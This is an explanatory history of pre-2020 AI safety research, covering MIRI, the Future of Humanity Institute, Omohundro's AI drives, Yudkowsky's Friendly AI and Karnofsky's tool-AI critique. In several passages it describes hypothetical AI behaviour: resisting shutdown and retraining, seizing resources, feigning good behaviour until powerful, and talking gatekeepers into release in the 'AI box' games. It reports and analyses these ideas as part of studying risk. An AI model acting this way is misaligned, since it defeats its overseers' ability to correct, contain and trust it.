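# AI safety research before 2020: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and their reception in mainstream AI

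## What was AI safety research before 2020, and which ideas did it start from?

Before 2020, "AI safety research" mostly meant studying the possibility that people might build machines more capable than themselves and then fail to control them. Few people worked on it, and most of them had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, or to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), part of the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024. The best-known figures were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who helped found the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who directed the FHI. In the second half of the 2010s, some machine-learning researchers took up related problems.

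The group had its own vocabulary. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. AI alignment, a term that became common only in the mid-2010s, is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. From about 2001 Yudkowsky wrote of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI designed to remain beneficial to people as it improves itself.

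### What the researchers feared

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) briefly set out the Singularity Institute's case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they worried that a very capable AI might have other uses for the scarce resources that people need to survive. It could, for instance, take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes, and people would die out as a side effect. They treated a "robot rebellion" by machines that hate people as science fiction.

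That differs from the more familiar worries about AI. In an ordinary engineering accident, a sensor, a brake or an operator fails. Here the machine does exactly what its design makes it do, and greater competence makes the outcome worse. A biased hiring program harms particular people now, and an auditor can count the applications it rejected, whereas the superintelligence worry concerned harm to everyone at once from machines that nobody had built. A weapon harms people because somebody aims it at them, but this worry didn't depend on anyone intending harm. At a workshop in Memphis in March 2008, the roboticist Ron Arkin ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro took up the remark in his own talk, telling the same audience that a chess robot could be dangerous too. He published the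 transcript as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*.

Later writers have disputed the separation. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should cover every harm from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy, and that reserving the name for future catastrophes is arbitrary. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) finds both meanings in American policy. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counts discrimination as a safety matter, while California's bill SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other. MIRI and the FHI had the narrower meaning in mind, the one concerned with catastrophes.

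### Turing, Wiener and Good

The worry that machines could take over is much older than either institute. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), traced it to 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would rule the world and urged his readers to destroy them all.

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, spoke twice on the radio around 1951 about machines that might outthink people. *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), which the BBC broadcast on 15 May according to the Turing archive at King's College, is mostly about whether a computer could imitate a brain. Near the end, Turing asked where people would stand if a machine thought better than they did. He said that even if they kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He called the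 danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it, if it came at all, within a thousand years. He was blunter in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, a talk for a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. In the lines that Muehlhauser quotes, he thought machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

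Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to the later argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) noted that checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy from records of past games could, after 10 to 20 hours of play, beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that a machine can produce more than its maker put into it. He added that a machine may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after it has finished, when it is too late to switch it off.

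In one of Wiener's examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine that has learned strategy from war games wins on points but sacrifices the nation, because the rules of the game left out what the nation cared about. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also compared intelligent machines with slaves, whose masters want them to be both clever and obedient, and thought that nobody could fully have both. Wang reads the essay as a warning that capable machines may question human control and seek to reverse it. Wiener does speak of dominance by machines, but in the factory example the owner is ruined because the machine does what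 he told it to do.

The idea of runaway improvement came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted on organism.earth). Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good welcomed the prospect, on the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. He claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

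In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge quoted these lines and complained that Good had not pursued their most disturbing consequences. The complaint fits the famous passage but is rather unfair to Good, who in 1970 explained why an off switch might not help. Muehlhauser quotes him as writing that the machine could recommend its own operators and see that they were well paid and too old to worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good wanted an association to study the question and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs to 1993, lists no such association. Turing, Wiener and Good gave talks and wrote essays on the subject, but none of them founded a research programme.

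### The basic argument

Between 2000 and 2012 Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom worked such remarks up into an argument with separate premises:

1. People may at some point build machines that surpass them in most intellectual work.
2. A machine's intelligence does not determine its goals.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and impossible to reach after a shutdown.
4. Human values are hard to specify, so the goals that engineers give a machine will probably leave out something important.

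Someone who accepts all four should expect a superintelligent machine to work against human interests unless its designers take special care, and to resist correction afterwards.

Yudkowsky and colleagues based the claim that machines may surpass people on Good's reasoning and a guess about hardware. If the missing ingredient is software, then by the time somebody finds it there may be more than enough computers to run many fast copies. They acknowledged that progress might slow, since the easiest improvements come first and later ones may take more effort, and they gave no date. The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. If machines overtook people over fifty years, the other premises would still apply, although people would have longer to notice and fix mistakes.

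In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom used the term "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He claimed only that such combinations are possible, not that programmers could easily install the goal of their choice. His best-known illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the earth and then parts of space into factories for them. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, attributes it to his earlier paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", from 2003. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that the owner can no longer stop production. Bostrom's choice of goal is deliberately silly, so that nobody can blame the disaster on bad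 intentions.

The premise about resources and shutdown comes from Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) opened his paper "The Basic AI Drives" with a chess-playing robot and claimed that, without special precautions, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, as Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had put it in the abstract on his website. The reasoning needs only the textbook rule for a rational agent, which picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

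$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $o$ ranges over possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of an outcome given the action, and $U(o)$ scores the outcome by the agent's goal. Suppose that $U$ counts games of chess won, and that the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if somebody unplugs it. An action that cuts the chance of unplugging by one percentage point then adds ten expected wins, so the robot takes it if doing so loses fewer than ten games, even though survival is not part of $U$. The same reasoning applies if $U$ measures paperclips or medical research instead. It also favours getting more energy and computing power and guarding $U$ against changes, since a robot reprogrammed to play checkers will win less chess. Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same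 means.

Omohundro used an argument from economics to explain why a real machine would calculate like this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money on every leg and never ending up better off. Omohundro argued that agents whose choices do not fit any utility function are open to similar losses, that competitors will exploit them, and that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove the flaw in advance. The theorem behind this is sound, but it does not show that engineers will build such agents or that a program will look for its own inconsistencies, both of which Omohundro predicted. One objection, in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), is that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the space of moves it searches. That is true of ordinary chess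 programs, but Omohundro had in mind a robot that plans in the physical world. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the shutdown point to friends, while adults in his audiences had stood up red in the face, shouting.

His chess robot also shows how a goal can be badly defined. If the programmers define success as the number in the robot's own win counter, the best plan is to increase the counter and never play. Chess has clear rules for winning, but Yudkowsky and colleagues held that human values are extremely complicated and that people cannot see the complexity by looking inward. Values also change, so an AI with the explicit morality of 1800, they wrote, might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The problem of badly defined goals had already appeared in fiction. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands",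 which Muehlhauser includes in his timeline, robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm end up lobotomising those who resist.

Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to get an AI's goals right at the start, perhaps by designing it to learn human values from observation and questions, because they did not think engineers could fix the problem by adding a conscience to a finished machine. They argued that an AI would keep its goals, good or bad, whenever its code was rewritten, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. An AI with bad goals might also behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so good behavior in early tests would be weak evidence that its goals were good.

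These arguments were about idealised agents. No such machine existed, so nobody could confirm or refute the arguments by experiment, and busy researchers could easily ignore them.

### The AI field around 2000

Most researchers did leave it alone, and the history of their field gave them reasons to. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the name "artificial intelligence" comes from, thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves called this perhaps the most infamous underestimate of the problem. Britain cut funding for AI research after a hostile government report in 1973, and in the late 1980s the market collapsed for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Researchers called these slumps "AI winters". By 2000 Good's forecast had not come true, and neither had Turing's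 guess that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's.

The AI systems that worked were narrow. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. Statistical methods were steadily improving speech recognition and fraud detection, and researchers built careers on measured gains of that kind. They often called this work "machine learning", a term with fewer bad associations than "AI". Discussing human-level machines earned researchers little professional credit. The discussion took place mostly in popular books and among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. In one such book, *Robot* (1998), Hans Moravec predicted human-level machines by 2040 and welcomed the prospect. *Timeline of AI safety* describes safety work between 2000 and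 2012 as closely tied to the transhumanist movement. Omohundro published in 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, a new venue for people who still wanted to discuss the subject. Even in 2015, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, described the ideas in his book *Superintelligence* as having emerged "at the margins of academic thought".

### A short chronology

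The dates below follow *Timeline of AI safety*.

- 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
- 2005: The FHI opens at Oxford.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking bring the worry to a wide public.
- 2015: AI researchers and safety advocates meet in Puerto Rico, an open letter on AI follows, and OpenAI starts with the support of Musk and Sam Altman.
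- 2020: OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a language model that sets off further debate about safety.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In November, at the first international AI safety summit, 28 countries sign the Bletchley Declaration.

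## How did a plan to build superhuman AI turn into MIRI?

The founders of the Singularity Institute wanted superhuman AI soon and planned to write it themselves. Yudkowsky was twenty for most of 2000 and never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He drafted a design called "Coding a Transhuman AI" in 1998, and in January 2000 he sent "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists. The Singularity, in Vinge's sense, is when people create minds greater than their own. Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology.

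MIRI's website now gives the founders' goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". But on Form 990, the yearly return on which American charities state their main purpose, the institute's answer for 2000 to 2006 was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", as the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes it. Both accounts could be accurate. Charities file the return after the year has ended, so the answer for 2000 probably dates from 2001, when Yudkowsky was publishing his first long work on Friendly AI. MIRI also has little reason to invent the older goal, which is awkward for an organisation that now wants all such development to stop.

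Both versions describe an engineering project. In July 2001 the institute started work on Flare, a programming language for writing the AI, and cancelled it in 2003.

### The change of mind

Hurrying made sense on the assumption that a mind far more intelligent than any person would also be more moral. Such a mind would work out what was right and do it, so nobody would need to design its goals, and in every year of delay people would die whom it could have saved. Yudkowsky gave up this assumption between 2000 and 2003. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* calls this his "naturalistic awakening", the realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. MIRI gives the same years and says it then turned most of its research to the problem.

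The reasoning appears in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length document published in June 2001, which has a long chapter on the habit of imagining machines as people. Yudkowsky argued that selfishness is a product of evolution, so an AI that did not evolve has no reason to be selfish or to rebel out of resentment. He meant this to be reassuring, but the same argument applies to kindness. If evolution gave people their concern for others, a machine with a different origin will lack that concern, however clever it is, unless somebody puts it there. This is close to what Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis.

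In 2001 Yudkowsky seems to have only partly changed his view. He still described a "truly perfect" Friendly AI as one that would do the right thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was. In 2004 he wrote about how easily an AI project could accidentally wipe out humanity.

### What a Friendly AI was supposed to do

*Creating Friendly AI* is much more about how to build a goal system than about which goals to put in it. Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI is stupid or misinformed, because the AI might improve itself and see through them. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could contain such an AI by force.

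Yudkowsky tested that last assumption in his "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI locked in a computer and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could let it out. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists three games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI each time. Three games between people are weak evidence about machines, but they count against the claim that a gatekeeper could simply refuse.

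Yudkowsky used an imaginary planet to illustrate how a Friendly AI should treat its programmers' instructions. Two parties there, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, and each believes that its own side has fewer accidents. Because both parties want fewer deaths, a Friendly traffic controller would work out which side is safer and direct the cars there, even if the party that programmed it had ordered it to use the other side. Yudkowsky wanted a real Friendly AI to be similarly sensitive to its programmers' intentions, including their intention that it should not depend on their mistakes.

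Yudkowsky knew the standard objection that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, may turn the whole solar system into computers and kill everyone in the process. He answered that the story only works because everyone who hears it immediately recognizes this as unfriendly. People evidently have some mental machinery for judging such cases, he argued, and an AI that fully understood it might not need clumsy safeguards. The argument is weak because an AI could understand people well enough to predict their horror and still carry on, if nothing in its goals referred to that horror.

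The document also had a chapter on policy. The table of contents puts a minus sign beside "Regulation" and "Relinquishment" and a plus sign beside "Selective Support".

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) took up what the AI's goals should be, a question the earlier document had mostly left open. He was reluctant to discuss it because he thought people argued about an AI's goals for fun. He thought the hard part was the technical problem of designing a goal that an AI would keep as it rewrote itself and that would not accidentally kill everyone. He wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

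His proposal starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so someone who hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and he wanted the first superintelligence to act on the volition of humanity as a whole. The AI should estimate what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", had become the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become a person who hates nobody, the AI should not count the murder among Fred's wishes.

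Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong with such an estimate. It might be unpredictable, which he called spread, or contradict itself, which he called muddle. It might also be so far from what people want now that they could not follow the explanation. He proposed that the AI act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, counting the strength of those wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so that a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a vague one held by 60%. The AI should also give more weight to a "no" than to a "yes". For example, if people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can grasp, that would be a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If the whole estimate became too chaotic,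 the AI should stop guessing and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

An obvious objection is that this lets a machine overrule people for their own good. Yudkowsky saw the danger of letting humans do the same. He wrote that a politician who claims to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protests should not be believed, and that friends should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to. He made an exception for a superintelligence because obeying Fred's literal orders could kill Fred. A more basic problem is that Yudkowsky had no procedure for computing a volition. He wrote that the AI takes a reading of Fred's brain, "does . . . something complicated", and produces an answer. He also did not show that humanity's wishes would agree on enough to act on, though the shutdown rule covers the case in which they don't.

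In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky still assumed that the institute would build the AI, and he now saw the danger as a reason to build it first. He wrote of getting the funding, finding the people and launching a superintelligence before anyone else built an AI that merely improved itself.

### California, the Summits and LessWrong

The institute needed money and staff for that. It hired its first executive director, Tyler Emerson, in March 2004 and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, led a fundraising drive in the winter of 2005–06 that matched donations up to $100,000, and he kept giving for years. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference whose subjects, according to MIRI, included robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine as well as AI.

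The Summit brought the institute an audience that did not necessarily share its fears. Holden Karnofsky, co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, watched the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Thiel, the institute's best-known donor, speak there and concluded that both probably disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil trusted transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might be supporting the institute because they liked the conference or ambitious technology, rather than because they accepted its main argument.

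In April 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers and that he planned to write a book about rationality to attract them. From 2006 he wrote the material as blog posts, first on Overcoming Bias, which he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong. LessWrong was a community blog that grew out of the posts and was running by 2009. The essays, which readers call the Sequences, cover human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI.

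The institute had two reasons to teach people how to think before offering them jobs. First, its conclusion sounded like science fiction, and Yudkowsky believed that ordinary habits of thought, such as picturing an AI as a resentful servant, led people astray. Nobody could settle the matter by experiment, so researchers had to be good at catching errors in arguments. Second, the institute needed money and researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, explained in 2012 that a serious research team would take at least a few million dollars a year and enough talented people who cared about the problem. The institute had had neither until shortly before then, so it had put most of its effort into building a movement that could supply both.

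This produced readers, donors and eventually researchers. It also meant that the institute recruited from people who already liked Yudkowsky's essays, and that its staff spent a lot of time on things other than AI. In notes from an interview with members of the institute, Karnofsky (2011) recorded that its president, Michael Vassar, was working on a plan for expert panels to sort out the scientific literature on topics such as diet.

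By 2010 the institute's official aim had changed too. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in a paper that year that it "aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". Building a Friendly AI was still its preferred way of doing so.

### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky looked into the institute because GiveWell's readers kept asking him about it. In a blog post by GiveWell (2010), he doubted that it was a strong opportunity for a donor, but he said he was open to changing his mind and planned to attend that year's Summit. In 2011 he tried out his main idea on Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. On 11 May 2012 he posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong. It became the site's most upvoted article at that point, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. The people he thanked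 for comments on the draft included Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic.

**Friendliness without testing.** Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the institute switched on a machine with a goal it had designed and proved Friendly, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof. He quoted LessWrong contributor Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where experts have later discovered that a security proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" badly. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and the institute itself said a small error here would be fatal.

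In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that most goals that look sensible at first glance would lead an AI to kill everyone, even if it provably kept those goals. A proof that the AI's goals stay stable was therefore only a minimum, and most of the safety had to come from choosing the right thing to prove. But he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that careful people would fail nine times out of ten. He thought human wishes were complicated but not infinitely so, and said he would be fairly relaxed if he had two hundred years to work on them and no penalty for wrong guesses. Karnofsky's complaint, however, was that the plan allowed no wrong guesses. Muehlhauser answered that a low chance of success is still better than not trying, which is true unless a safer alternative exists, and Karnofsky thought one did.

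**Tools and agents.** Google Maps, Karnofsky pointed out, is much better than he is at planning routes, and it is not trying to get him anywhere. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and he can ignore it. He described the difference as two programs with the same first step:

1. Calculate which action $A$ would maximise some quantity $P$, given a fixed set of data $D$.
2. An agent then carries out $A$. A tool shows the user a summary of $A$, its likely effects and the alternatives.

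Most software can run as a tool, so he expected that AGI could too. A tool AGI would have no reason to deceive anyone, because nothing in either step tells it to get its plan adopted. People could use it to test proposed goals safely, and it might advance the theory of Friendliness so much that all earlier work on it would be obsolete. It bothered him that the institute had hardly discussed the possibility. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which the institute's supporters often recommended to him, defined an AI as a system with goals and so assumed the point in dispute.

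Karnofsky had also considered the reply that somebody would build an agent anyway to win a race for power. He thought a programmer that reckless would not use a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy would be security measures against such people.

Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to write in English but hard to write in mathematics. Google Maps can show a route because the user knows what a route is. But no human could check a DNA sequence that an AI proposed as a cure for cancer, and the AI's only explanation might be billions of steps of calculation. Engineers would then want it to choose explanations that people can understand, which means choosing words for their effect on the listener. To show the danger, he borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader in which a patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. Nobody has told the machine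 to act in the world, but it answers that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

He also denied that tools are the normal form of software. A computer reallocates its memory without a user's approval, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. People notice the programs that wait for their approval and overlook the rest. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that when one of his scripts answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer, and eventually it runs unattended.

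Karnofsky then suggested a version that uses AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan and print it by a fixed method, without choosing the words for their effect. People could then question the plan, adjust the program and act only when they were satisfied. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only pursue goals about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and that nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. He also doubted that any fixed method could make an alien plan understandable.

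This is a problem for the tool idea because a fixed printout can't manipulate its readers but may mean nothing to them, while an explanation tailored to them may make sense but also manipulate them.

Karnofsky also thought that the institute was preparing for one very specific future, in which AGI arrives in a sudden jump, before other software has changed the world beyond recognition. He compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He argued that "intelligent" and "Friendly" might be hard to separate in practice, since engineers had judged IBM's quiz-playing program Watson by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. Muehlhauser replied that the case for the work did not depend on a sudden jump. He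 argued that machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people like, so somebody should study how to improve the odds. That claim is more modest than the one Karnofsky was attacking and easier to defend, but it gives less support to an institute that hoped to build the first AGI itself.

Karnofsky saw few impressive endorsements of the institute, few publications per person and no achievements that would test the staff's belief in their own superior rationality. He had enjoyed reading most of the Sequences, but he thought they were about as good evidence of the writer's rationality as good essays on basketball are of their author's ability to play. In 2009, somebody had stolen $118,803 from the institute, whose budget that year was $541,080.

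Muehlhauser conceded most of this. He had read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered in the institute's writings. He explained that two former employees had taken the money, and that the institute had won judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars. He still thought his colleagues were more rational than most people, but admitted they had often overestimated themselves.

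**The value of a donation.** Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a gift. Suppose that a donation has one chance in a trillion of saving $10^{16}$ future lives. Its expected value is then

$$10^{-12} \times 10^{16} = 10^{4}$$

or 10,000 lives, far more than the same money could save elsewhere. Karnofsky rejected the reasoning as a case of "Pascal's Mugging", in which anyone can demand money by promising a large enough reward, however improbable. He noted that Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected it too. Donors who cared about existential risk would do better, he argued, to put their money in a fund for later use, since withholding it would push the institute to improve. Muehlhauser answered that the chance of making a difference was not tiny, and that reforming an organisation which already had donors and experience was easier than starting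 another.

### Muehlhauser's reforms and the new name

The reforms had begun before the critique appeared. Muehlhauser arrived as a research fellow in September 2011 and soon became executive director, with no management experience. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he wrote that when he phoned the institute's advisors, most of them said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He introduced a donor database, a strategic plan, proper bookkeeping and expense tracking, all of which he said came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. In his view, the obstacle had been a failure of "general rationality", which the institute itself taught, rather than a lack of money.

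Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. One commenter, who had watched several other charities take years to learn the same lessons, thought the institute had been quite normal. Another suggested that if its staff had neglected the standard advice on running a charity, they might also have neglected the basics of AI when they disagreed with mainstream researchers. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser claimed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

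He then narrowed the institute's work. It sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University, a more optimistic Silicon Valley organisation, and cut back its outreach. In January 2013 it dropped "Singularity" from its name, added "Research", and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (The overview in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the change to 2012, but MIRI's own history gives 2013.) From 2013 the staff concentrated on mathematical problems that they thought anyone building a safe AGI would have to solve.

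## What did the Future of Humanity Institute add at Oxford?

Nick Bostrom was writing about existential risks from machine intelligence by 2001, while Yudkowsky was still changing his mind. The two corresponded and belonged to the Extropians, a transhumanist mailing list. But Bostrom had several degrees and, by 2003, a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. This put him in a position to hire people into ordinary academic jobs to think about human extinction, which the Singularity Institute could not do.

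### James Martin's money

FHI's money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history (Ough, 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). Bostrom heard about the plan from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI legend, Oxford seated Bostrom beside Martin at a donors' dinner, where Bostrom won him over, though Bostrom no longer remembers when each dinner took place. A small part of the gift paid for a few people at FHI for three years.

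Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked at the institute from January 2006 until it closed, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He writes that academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a single discipline. FHI started with none of these, so it is hard to see who else would have paid for it.

FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. Their first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was about improving memory and other mental abilities. Sandberg admits that they did some of this work to pay the bills. The staff produced the "deliverables" that the grant required and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about. They also had to write papers in a form that other academics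 would recognise, and some of their hires had to satisfy faculty members from outside FHI.

Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters. Karnofsky's complaint about too few publications would not have applied to FHI, though only a small share of this early work concerned AI.

FHI's staff started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. In 2008 they held a conference on global catastrophic risks, with Yudkowsky among the speakers, and Bostrom co-edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* for Oxford University Press, with chapters on dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also co-wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge handbook. Ough sees this as the moment when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

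Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" had explained why extinction deserved so much attention. If the universe could support enormous numbers of happy lives, every year of delay in settling it loses some of them, which gives anyone who wants to maximise total happiness a reason to hurry. But Bostrom argued that safety matters much more than speed, because the universe will last so long that a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of its potential, whereas extinction would lose all of it. The argument depends on giving possible future people much the same weight as living ones, which many philosophers reject.

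### The turn to AI

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks in general. Its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts, and its members also wrote research papers. FHI hired two technical researchers for AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. It also wound down most of its work on enhancement, which Sandberg says had come to look minor by comparison. In a 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined how people might control an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky was urging the Singularity Institute to consider something very similar that year.

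FHI could also host conferences that academics would attend. At its first conference on AI, in January 2011, it circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, and one of the speakers was Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In December 2012, Oxford hosted the yearly conference on artificial general intelligence, and FHI followed it with a meeting on how such machines would affect the world. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote at a third conference in September 2013, where the philosopher Daniel Dennett also spoke. Through these events, people who built AI systems heard Bostrom's conclusions before the book made them famous, though speaking at one didn't imply agreement.

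### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom first considers five routes to superintelligence: writing an AI, scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, selecting embryos for intelligence, connecting brains to machines, and organising people into better networks. He thinks AI is the most likely route because people can copy software, edit it and give it more memory, which they can't do with a brain. He also borrows Yudkowsky's suggestion that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein may be smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a machine might spend very little time at roughly human level.

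Next he asks how fast this would happen, and answers with a simple formula:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimization power, and $R$ is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further improvements. While a fixed team of engineers does the work and the difficulty stays the same, $I$ rises in a straight line. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do. Effort then grows with intelligence. If $O = cI$ for some constant $c$, and $R$ stays constant, the solution is

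$$I(t) = I_0\,e^{ct/R}$$

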